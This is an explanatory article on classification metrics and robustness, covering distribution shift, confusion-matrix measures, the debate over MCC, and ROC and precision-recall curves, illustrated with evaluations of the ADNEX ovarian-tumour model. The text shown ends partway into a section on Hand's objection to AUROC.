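# Validation metrics for AI systems by model type, and what they show about robustness

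## What a validation metric measures and what robustness means

A validation metric is a number that summarises how well an AI model's outputs match the right answers on a set of test cases. The best known is accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. There are dozens of others, because models produce different kinds of output and users mind some errors more than others. People who build, buy or regulate models use these metrics to decide how far to trust a model. Often they also want to know whether the model is robust, meaning that it will still work next year, in another hospital or with a worse camera. A high value on a validation metric is only limited evidence of robustness.

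ADNEX, a medical model, can serve as a running example. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used these women's data to compare 32 performance measures.

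A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For ADNEX, x is what the clinic knows about the patient and her tumour before the operation. The label y is the right answer, here 1 for malignant and 0 for benign. ADNEX returns a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of malignancy, which is not true of many other classifiers' scores. A threshold converts the score into a decision. The usual recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, so a woman with an estimated risk of 10% or more counts as high risk and becomes a candidate for more advanced surgery.

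The training set is the data used to fit the model. The test set contains other cases, which developers keep out of the fitting so that they can estimate the finished model's error. Machine-learning practitioners usually set aside a third portion of the data, called the validation set, for choosing settings such as the learning rate. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) uses the term this way. The name is confusing because in medical statistics, and in the phrase "validation metric", validation means evaluating a finished model.

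### A metric as an estimate of an average

Suppose that cases come from a distribution P, a source that produces pairs (x, y) with fixed frequencies. Choose a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the output gets worse. The expected loss of the model is then

R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)],

the average loss over everything P could produce. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has all the cases. What the tester has is n of them, and the average loss over those n cases is the estimate of R_P(f). If L is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, R_P(f) is the error rate and 1 − R_P(f) is the accuracy. Some metrics fit the formula only with a little stretching. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is an average over the flagged cases alone, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative case. All of them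 still depend on P.

An estimate from a finite test set varies with the luck of the draw. Each case comes out right with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). For n independent cases the standard error of the accuracy is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model has an accuracy of 80% on 894 cases, the standard error is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/894) = 0.013, and a 95% interval of about two standard errors on each side runs from 77% to 83%. Many studies are much smaller. The systematic review *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* covered 47 studies that tested ADNEX on new patients, with a median sample of 261 and a range from 24 to 4905. For the same 80% accuracy, the interval is roughly 64% to 96% at 24 cases, which is too wide to be useful, 75% to 85% at 261 cases, and about one point either way at 4905.

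The formula assumes independent cases. Five scans of one patient carry less information than scans of five patients, so counting them as five independent cases makes the interval too narrow. More importantly, the standard error covers only the variation between samples from P. Ten million test cases from P would bring it close to zero, but R_Q(f) would still be unknown for any other distribution Q.

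### Robust to what?

Robustness is a claim about those other distributions. A model is robust over a set of distributions, within a tolerance α, if

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ α for every Q in the set.

Freiesleben and Grote give a more general definition of robustness, which has four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain that limits the changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. It requires that d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for all m in the domain, where d is a distance, T is the target, α is the tolerance, and do(M) = m means setting the modifier M to the value m. With expected loss as the target and the data distribution as the modifier, this is nearly the inequality above, except that d also grows when the loss improves.

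The claim that a model is robust is neither true nor false until its terms are specified, including the set of distributions on which the model must perform well. A model that is right on 95% of cases from P is trivially robust if the set contains only P. If the set contains every possible distribution, the model is not robust, because one of those distributions consists entirely of cases it gets wrong, and its accuracy there is zero. Even a model that makes no errors on P fails if the set includes distributions in which the right answers are reversed. In practice, people interpret an unspecified claim according to the concerns of their own field. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) distinguishes resistance to attackers, transfer to a different population, and the older statistical sense of insensitivity to small violations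 of a model's assumptions, and finds little overlap among them.

Stating the set is necessary, but a requirement over a reasonable-looking set can still be impossible to meet. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the model classifies an image as a 2, it must also classify every realistic image within some small fixed distance as a 2. Suppose also that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through realistic intermediate stages. Then an image classified as a 2 can be morphed into one classified as a 7 in steps shorter than the fixed distance. The requirement forces the model to classify every image along the way as a 2, including the last, which is a contradiction. Only a model that classifies every image as a 2, or none, can meet the requirement. The morphing assumption is open to question,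 but Hornischer's main theorem uses other premises instead. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic notion of robustness. The inequality above is closer to that notion, since it limits an average over cases and tolerates some failures.

Robustness is also separate from good performance. In an example from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The first model is more robust because its accuracy drops less, but it is still less accurate on the shifted data. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) extends the point to a model that performs badly everywhere, which still counts as robust. A drop in performance therefore tells a buyer little unless they also know the starting level.

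The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) makes the same distinction in ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on neural networks that may still change. It treats performance as how well a system works in typical conditions, and robustness as what happens to that performance in alternate, extreme or unwanted ones. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, such as a cheap microphone, background talk, or English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside that use, such as Austrian German. Users in Austria would want to know how well the system works for them, even though the developers never promised that it would handle Austrian speakers.

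ISO's "domain" is the range of inputs the developers intend the system to handle, whereas machine-learning researchers usually call data in-distribution or out-of-distribution by comparison with the training data. For example, a noisy recording is in-domain for the German recogniser but out-of-distribution if the training set contained only clean studio speech.

ISO's general definition of robustness refers to maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no useful model can do if the phrase is taken literally. Under the more specific requirements that follow, an organisation must document the intended domain and the unusual conditions or alternate domains it has in mind. If it measures robustness by the drop in performance, it must also set the largest acceptable drop before the test. The documented domains and conditions define the set of distributions, and the largest acceptable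 drop is the tolerance α.

### Three ways for data to change

In one of ISO's cases, which involves no unusual inputs, the developers of a recogniser expect equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of speakers in use are male. If accuracy were 95% for men and 85% for women (invented figures), overall accuracy would be 93% instead of the expected 90%, even though the model performs the same as before on each group. If 80% of speakers were female instead, overall accuracy would be 87%. Distribution shift is the general name for any such difference between the validation data and the data in use.

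The standard classification starts from two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y) = P(x) P(y|x).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sets out which of these four pieces change and which stay fixed under each type of shift.

**Label shift** changes P(y) and holds P(x|y) fixed. For example, a tumour model moves from a specialist centre, where 49% of tumours are malignant, to a clinic where 10% are, but malignant and benign tumours each look the same as before. P(y|x) also changes, even though the definition of "malignant" doesn't, because the probability of cancer given certain findings depends on how common cancer is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of malignancy given the findings are the odds before seeing them multiplied by a factor that depends only on P(x|y). Findings that meant a 50% risk at the specialist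 centre mean a risk of about 10% at the clinic.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) and holds P(y|x) fixed. For example, the hospital starts to see older patients, but a woman with given characteristics runs the same risk as before. Prevalence, the share of malignant tumours, may well rise as a result, so a change in prevalence does not prove label shift. The share of malignant tumours that the model catches at a fixed threshold stays the same under label shift but can change under covariate shift. Probabilities that were correct for each input remain correct under covariate shift.

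**Concept shift** changes P(y|x), the relation between inputs and answers, and P(x|y) changes with it. For example, pathologists might redraw the line between benign and malignant, so the same findings get a different label. González and colleagues don't specify whether P(x) and P(y) also change. In the purest case, P(x) stays fixed, so monitoring the inputs cannot reveal the shift and someone has to check the answers.

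The types of shift defined above can overlap. If benign and malignant tumours never looked alike, a change in prevalence would alter P(x) but not P(y|x), so it would be both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues rule this out by requiring that P(x|y) also change under covariate shift. Terminology varies too, despite attempts to standardise it such as *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with COVID-19, where a dry cough and loss of smell became less common symptoms as the virus mutated. That is a change in P(x|y), so it is concept shift under the definitions above.

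These definitions distinguish kinds of shift but don't measure their size. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to measure both kinds using optimal transport, which compares two distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always scores better on the data used to fit it than on new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrate this with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted models for death within 28 days using 14 predictors, 10 of which were pure noise, and scored each model by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to all the patients reached 0.815. Models fitted to small subsets and evaluated on those same subsets scored from 0.7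 to just under 1.

Internal validation corrects for this optimism. It estimates performance in the population that supplied the training data, either by holding some cases back or by resampling. In bootstrapping, the developers draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, and repeat the entire model-building procedure on it. They then compare the resulting model's performance on that sample and on the original data. The average gap over about 500 repetitions is the optimism, which they subtract from the performance originally measured on the training data. Collins and colleagues prefer this to a single random split, which in small datasets leaves too few cases for either building or testing the model.

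External validation tests the finished model on data from another place, time or setting, such as the 894 women in the ADNEX study. In the notation above, internal validation estimates R_P(f), and an external validation estimates R_Q(f) for one particular Q. If that Q closely resembles P, the study checks little more than whether the result can be reproduced. A Q that differs more from P gives more evidence about whether the model works in other settings. A robustness claim covers every Q in a stated set, including those that nobody has sampled. For this reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated". Performance varies between hospitals and over the years, and good results in several places make success in the next one more likely but don't guarantee it.

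The tester first has to choose a loss that suits the task. The choice depends mainly on what the model outputs. ISO's draft refers to one standard for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, and another for language tasks.

| Output | Example | Question the metric must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Malignant or benign | How often is the label right, and which errors occur? |
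| Probability | A 30% risk of malignancy | Do positive cases get higher values, and do events occur as often as predicted? |
| Number | Tomorrow's electricity demand | How large is the error, in units that matter to the user? |
| Region | The outline of a tumour on a scan | How much do the predicted and true regions overlap? |
| Ranking | Search results | Are the relevant items near the top? |
| Cluster | Groups of similar patients | Do the groups match known categories or, without any, hold together? |
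| Text | A summary of a medical report | Is the content correct, given that many wordings would do? |
| Action | An agent booking a trip | Did the actions reach the goal, without damage on the way, and would they again? |

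## The confusion matrix and accuracy

A confusion matrix counts test cases by their true class and the class the model assigned them. With two classes it has four cells, and all the measures in this section are calculated from their counts. Van Calster and colleagues give the counts for ADNEX, which flagged 578 of the 894 women as high risk at the 10% threshold.

| | Flagged (risk 10% or more) | Not flagged | Total |
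|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 414 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 434 |
| Benign | 164 false positives (FP) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 460 |
| Total | 578 | 316 | 894 |

Some authors put the predictions in the rows instead, so it is worth checking the headings before reading a table like this one.

Accuracy is the share of women in the two correct cells, 710 out of 894, or 79.4%. It doesn't show that ADNEX raised about eight false alarms for every cancer it missed. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. ADNEX flagged 95.4% of the malignant tumours (sensitivity) and left 64.3% of the benign ones unflagged (specificity).

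Both of those rates are conditional on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows before the operation. A woman who has just received her result needs a rate conditional on the model's output. If ADNEX flagged her tumour, the chance that it is malignant is the PPV, 71.6%. If it did not, the chance that the tumour is benign is the negative predictive value (NPV), 93.7%, which leaves a 6.3% chance of cancer. Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV and NPV more practical for this reason.

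The other measures combine several cells into one number.

| Measure | Formula | ADNEX | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/n | 0.794 | What share of all women got the right label? |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP/(TP + FN) | 0.954 | What share of malignant tumours did the model flag? |
| Specificity | TN/(TN + FP) | 0.643 | What share of benign tumours did it leave unflagged? |
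| PPV (precision) | TP/(TP + FP) | 0.716 | What share of flagged tumours were malignant? |
| NPV | TN/(TN + FN) | 0.937 | What share of unflagged tumours were benign? |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity)/2 | 0.799 | What is the average success rate over the two classes? |
| Youden index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.597 | How much more often does the model flag malignant tumours than benign ones? |
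| Diagnostic odds ratio | (TP × TN)/(FP × FN) | 37.4 | How many times higher are the odds of cancer after a flag than without one? |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0.818 | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − c)/(1 − c) | 0.592 | How far does agreement with the truth exceed chance? |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.625 | How strongly do labels and truth correlate, from −1 to 1? |

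In the formula for kappa, c is the accuracy expected by chance. A model that flagged 578 women at random would be right about 49.6% of the time, because (434 × 578 + 460 × 316)/894² = 0.496. ADNEX's accuracy of 79.4% is 59% of the way from 49.6% to 100%, so its kappa is 0.59.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) maps 22 measures derived from the four counts in the confusion matrix. None contains information that the counts lack, and some are near duplicates. The Youden index, for instance, is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one.

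### Rare classes and the accuracy paradox

In an invented example, 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease. A rule that never flags anyone is right about the 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99%. A screening model that flags 90 of the sick people and 495 of the healthy ones is right about 9,495 people, so its accuracy is about 95%. The screening model is useful but has lower accuracy than the rule, a result known as the accuracy paradox.

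The cause is visible if one writes accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity,

where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, specificity carries 99% of the weight and sensitivity hardly matters. The problem is not confined to silly rules. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, note that several trained classifiers also lean towards the larger class when the data are unbalanced. An accuracy figure therefore needs the share of the largest class next to it. For ADNEX that share is 51.5%, so 79.4% is a real improvement. For a 1% condition, 99% is no improvement at all.

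| Measure | Never flags | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.25 |
| MCC | 0/0, by convention 0 | 0.36 |

Balanced accuracy, F1, kappa and MCC all rank the two models correctly, but their scores for the screening model vary widely because each metric omits some aspect of performance.

**Balanced accuracy** gives each of the two classes half the weight, however few cases it has. It does not measure how many false alarms there are for each true one. The screening model has a balanced accuracy of 0.93, yet 495 of its 585 flags are wrong, a PPV of 15%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, warns that even a low false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when nearly everyone is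 healthy. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) notes that balanced accuracy does not reflect low precision, whereas MCC does.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The screening model's precision of 15% and recall of 90% have an ordinary average of 53% but an F1 of 26%. F1 does not count true negatives, so adding another 100,000 healthy people, all correctly unflagged, would not change it. That is reasonable for a search engine, where the number of irrelevant pages left out doesn't matter, but in a clinic each true negative is a person spared an unnecessary procedure.

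F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. For ADNEX, it is 0.82 with malignant as the positive class and 0.76 with benign. Chicco and Jurman construct a more extreme case with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The classifier flags 90 of the sick and all 9 of the healthy, so it does not distinguish the two groups. Its F1 is 0.95 with sick as the positive class and 0 with healthy. Its accuracy is 0.90, while its MCC is −0.03.

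F_β, a variant of F1, treats recall as β times as important as precision. Its formula is (1 + β²)TP/((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP). With β = 2, ADNEX scores 0.89. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that F1 was among the most widely used metrics on benchmarks, but found a β other than 1 only once.

**MCC** uses all four cells and does not change if the positive and negative classes are swapped. It is undefined when a row or column of the table is empty, as for the rule that never flags. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros in the empty cells with a small number and take the limit as it approaches zero, which gives an MCC of 0. Like F1 and kappa, MCC depends on prevalence, so its values are hard to compare between test sets with different class proportions. It also does not measure how much worse one type of error is than the other.

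### Should MCC be the default?

Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over accuracy and F1. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extend the case in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) propose MCC as the standard metric for two-class problems. Their main argument is that a high MCC guarantees that sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value are all high, and that no other widely used summary of the confusion matrix does.

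The algebra supports them. For any model better than chance,

MCC² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1).

Neither factor can exceed 1. If MCC is 0.9, the product is 0.81, so both factors and all four rates must be at least 0.81. This lower bound falls quickly as MCC decreases. At ADNEX's MCC of 0.625, it is only 0.39, while the actual rates run from 0.64 to 0.95.

Their example with real data is less convincing. In the 2020 paper, Chicco and Jurman trained five classifiers on gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a patient by looking at the most similar ones, had the highest accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.87). Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest MCC (0.55, against 0.48 for the nearest-neighbour method). Chicco and Jurman prefer MCC's ranking because gradient boosting did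 fairly well on both classes, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 69%, whereas the nearest-neighbour method had 92% and 52%. Each test set held only about 12 people, so the ranking is unreliable even when averaged over ten runs. Gradient boosting is also not clearly the better choice. Compared with the nearest-neighbour method, it misses seven more of every hundred cancers but gives 17 fewer false alarms per hundred healthy people. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, which MCC doesn't take into account.

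Van Calster and colleagues call seven measures "inadvisable" for models that support medical decisions: accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Youden index, the diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1 and MCC. A threshold of 10% means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one, so a missed cancer counts nine times as much as a false alarm. The formulas for the seven measures do not include this weighting.

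Weighting the errors can change which model looks better. A hypothetical competitor to ADNEX that misses 60 of the 434 malignant tumours and flags 60 of the 460 benign ones would have an accuracy of 0.87, an F1 of 0.86 and an MCC of 0.73. It would beat ADNEX on these three measures and on the other four. But the doctors' weighting counts each missed cancer as nine false positives. ADNEX's weighted errors then total 20 × 9 + 164 = 344, and the competitor's total 60 × 9 + 60 = 600, which makes the competitor much worse. Van Calster and colleagues would use net benefit, which includes the weighting, and would report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, only as description.

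The two camps have partly different situations in mind. Chicco and Jurman (2023) compute MCC at a threshold of 0.5, the usual convention in machine learning, which in effect treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious. For comparing methods on a public dataset when nobody has said how serious each error is, MCC is a better default than accuracy or F1, because a model cannot get a high MCC while performing poorly on one class. Even then, MCC may work less well for very rare events. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) simulated prevalences from 1% down to one in a million and found that the threshold with the best MCC varied between 0.53 and 0.99.

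A hospital that has chosen a 10% threshold has decided how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and for that hospital the objection holds. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand and Christen, 2024) argues more generally that the measure has to match the aim of the classification, which makes a universal default hard to justify. Whichever summary measure a study uses, it should report the four counts so that readers can calculate the others.

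### More than two classes

With K classes, the table has K rows and K columns. The diagonal cells count correct labels, and each other cell counts cases of one class that were labelled as another. Here is an invented example with 100 tumours, some of them borderline, meaning they have low malignant potential.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled borderline | Labelled invasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
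| Benign | 76 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Borderline | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Invasive | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The model's accuracy is 86%, but the off-diagonal cells show that it calls seven of the ten borderline tumours benign. It makes the opposite error, calling a benign tumour borderline, only twice in 80 cases. A developer who sees this might look for more borderline cases to train on.

Sensitivity, precision and F1 for one class treat that class as positive and all others as negative. The F1 scores are 0.93 for benign, 0.27 for borderline and 0.76 for invasive tumours. There are two common ways to combine them. The macro average is their mean, 0.65, which gives each class equal weight. The micro average applies the F1 formula once to the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes, which gives 0.86.

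The micro F1 of 0.86 equals the accuracy because each case has exactly one label. Every error is then a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the class the model chose, so the two totals are equal and the formula for F1 reduces to the share of correct labels. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) and Baygin and colleagues both point this out. Reporting both accuracy and micro F1 for such a task therefore gives the same number twice. Similarly, the macro average of recall is the balanced accuracy, here (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.80)/3 = 0.65.

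The two averages can also rank models differently. Suppose a second model gets 68 benign, 7 borderline and 8 invasive tumours right. Its accuracy, and so its micro F1, drops to 0.83, but its macro recall rises from 0.65 to 0.78, because it makes eight more mistakes on benign tumours and five fewer on borderline ones. The first model is better if the goal is the fewest errors overall, but the second is better if all three classes need to work. Macro averages are noisy when classes are small. With only ten borderline cases, each one moves the macro recall by more than three points.

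Averaging the F1 scores weighted by each class's number of cases gives the first model 0.84, but the large class then dominates the result again. Definitions of multi-class F1 are also inconsistent, as *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* notes, so "F1 = 0.84" alone is hard to interpret for a task with many classes.

### What the table discards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) lists the confusion matrix, balanced accuracy, micro and macro averages, MCC and kappa as robustness metrics. On a single test set, these metrics measure only performance, and the confusion matrix leaves out much of what would explain a drop in performance under other conditions.

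A confusion matrix does not record the inputs. The 20 cancers that ADNEX missed might be scattered at random, or they might all be small tumours or come from one ultrasound machine, but the false-negative count is 20 in every case. The matrix also omits the model's confidence, so a woman with an estimated risk of 11% and a woman with 95% both count as flagged. It covers only one threshold. Clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted named thresholds from 5% to 40%, and each would produce a different matrix, which is why testers draw ROC curves. The matrix also does not separate subgroups, such as women before and after menopause.

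Two models can have identical tables and still classify many patients differently. A second model with exactly ADNEX's four counts could miss 20 other malignant tumours and raise its 164 false alarms about other benign ones. The two models would disagree on 40 + 328 = 368 of the 894 women (41%), yet every measure in this section would be the same for both.

Two models with the same overall sensitivity can also miss cancers in different groups of people. Suppose that 134 of the 434 women with malignant tumours were premenopausal and 300 were postmenopausal (an invented split). Model A misses 6 of the premenopausal women and 14 of the postmenopausal women, so its sensitivity is 95.5% in the first group and 95.3% in the second. Model B misses 20 of the premenopausal women and none of the postmenopausal women. Both have an overall sensitivity of 95.4%. In a clinic that treats only premenopausal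 women, if each model's sensitivity for that group stays the same, A will detect 95.5% of the cancers and B will detect 85.1%.

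## ROC curves and precision-recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's errors at every threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of negative cases that the model flags, on the horizontal axis. ADNEX's confusion matrix at the 10% threshold gives one point on its curve, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and an FPR of 35.7%. At a higher threshold, ADNEX flags fewer malignant and fewer benign tumours, so the point moves down and to the left.

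Eight invented cases are enough to draw an ROC curve. The four positive cases have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four negative cases have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the model flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Each time the threshold drops past a score, the model flags one more case, which moves the curve up by a quarter if the case is positive or right by a quarter if it is negative.

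| Threshold | Case added | Sensitivity | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | positive | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | negative | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | negative | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | positive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The area under this staircase is 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125. Counting correctly ranked pairs gives the same number. The 4 positive and 4 negative cases form 16 pairs, each with one positive and one negative. The negative with score 0.7 ranks below two of the positives, the one with 0.4 ranks below three, and the other two rank below all four. That makes 13 correctly ranked pairs out of 16, or 0.8125. The results agree because the plot divides into 16 squares, one for each pair, and a square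 lies under the curve exactly when its positive case outscores its negative case. A tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for the ADNEX study, which has 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one positive and one negative case.

The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well a receiver tells a signal from noise. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, trace its later spread to radiology, clinical diagnosis and machine learning. Its pairwise interpretation matched the actual task in psychology experiments, where the experimenter presented two stimuli and the subject had to pick the one that contained the signal. Doctors rarely face that task, because they see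 one woman at a time and have no guarantee that exactly one of the next two has cancer.

### What the ranking leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged at 0.91. No woman would then have an estimated risk above 1%, so at the 10% threshold ADNEX would flag nobody and its sensitivity would fall from 95.4% to zero. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate the two classes. It does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

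A model can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Using a public sample of intensive-care records, Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital and found a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, although the probabilities for the African American patients were badly miscalibrated. Anyone who had looked only at AUROC would have concluded that the model served African American patients better. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish a difference in either AUROC or calibration.

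The area also does not show the shape of the curve. Suppose another model ranks the same eight cases with one positive first, then one negative, three positives and three negatives. Like the original model, it ranks 13 of 16 pairs correctly. At an FPR of zero, it catches one positive case and the original catches two. At an FPR of 0.25, it catches all four and the original catches three. The curves cross, so which model is better depends on whether the user can tolerate a false alarm.

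### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Testers usually approximate the area under this curve (AUPRC) by the average precision. To calculate it, they set the threshold at each positive case's score in turn and average the resulting precisions. For the original eight cases, this gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67)/4 = 0.85.

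By Bayes' rule, at prevalence π,

precision = π × sensitivity/(π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × FPR).

Precision therefore changes with prevalence even when the model ranks cases as well as before. Replacing each of the four negatives with ten that have the same score lowers prevalence from 50% to 9%. Sensitivity and FPR stay the same at every threshold, and AUROC remains 0.81. But at a recall of 75%, precision falls from 0.75 to 3/13 = 0.23, and the average precision falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The baseline also changes, since a random ranking has an AUPRC of about π. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, and comparing AUPRCs between datasets with different prevalences is unsafe. ADNEX's AUPRC of 0.89 comes from a sample in which 49% of the tumours were malignant.

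The formula also shows that, at a given recall and prevalence, a lower FPR means a higher precision. So if one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve does too, and it has the larger area under both. The two areas can rank the models differently only when the ROC curves cross. The ROC curves of the two eight-case models do cross, and the models have equal AUROCs but average precisions of 0.85 and 0.80.

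### Does AUROC mislead when positives are rare?

Davis and Goadrich (2006) and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) are the usual references for preferring precision-recall curves when one class is rare. The earlier screening example, with 1% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and a 5% FPR, illustrates why. The model's point on the ROC plot is close to the ideal top left corner. But only 15% of the people the model flags have the disease, and only the precision-recall plot shows this.

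This is a sound argument about what to display. Van Calster and colleagues reject the further claim by some critics that AUROC overestimates performance on rare classes, and the arithmetic supports them. The screening model separates sick from healthy people well, and its precision is low because the disease is rare. AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC in such data because it measures something else. Van Calster and colleagues also object that AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine, and has no clear interpretation of its own.

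Whether AUPRC is better for choosing between models is a separate matter. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compared the improvements that each area rewards. They show that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t)/P(score > t)],

where t is the score of a random positive case. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above t. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there count for more.

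The original eight cases contain two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The negative at 0.7 ranks just above the positive at 0.6, and the negative at 0.4 ranks just above the positive at 0.3. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPRC from 0.85 to 0.92, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.89.

The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which errors matter, not only on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list gets attention, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. For early cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because the errors that lead to missed cancers lie low in the ranking. The case for this second recommendation is weaker, since AUROC gives those errors only the same weight as the rest.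 If the people running a screening programme know how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, they would do better with a measure that weights the errors accordingly.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which the condition is more common, since their members tend to have higher scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with a prevalence of 5% and another with 1%. At each step they tried up to 15 random changes to the ranking and kept the one that gave the best AUPRC. AUROC within the 1% group fell. When they selected by overall AUROC instead, AUROC rose within both groups. On four real datasets, where the groups' prevalences differed less, the effect was mild and sometimes absent.

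The belief that AUPRC is better for unbalanced data has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that assert it. Of these, 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often cited for it argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but not that the area under it is the better measure.

### Hand's objection and the replies

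A more basic objection to AUROC applies at any prevalence. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC implicitly weights errors by how serious they are, and that these weights differ for each model. Hand acknowledges the appeal of a metric that doesn't require users to choose the weights themselves.

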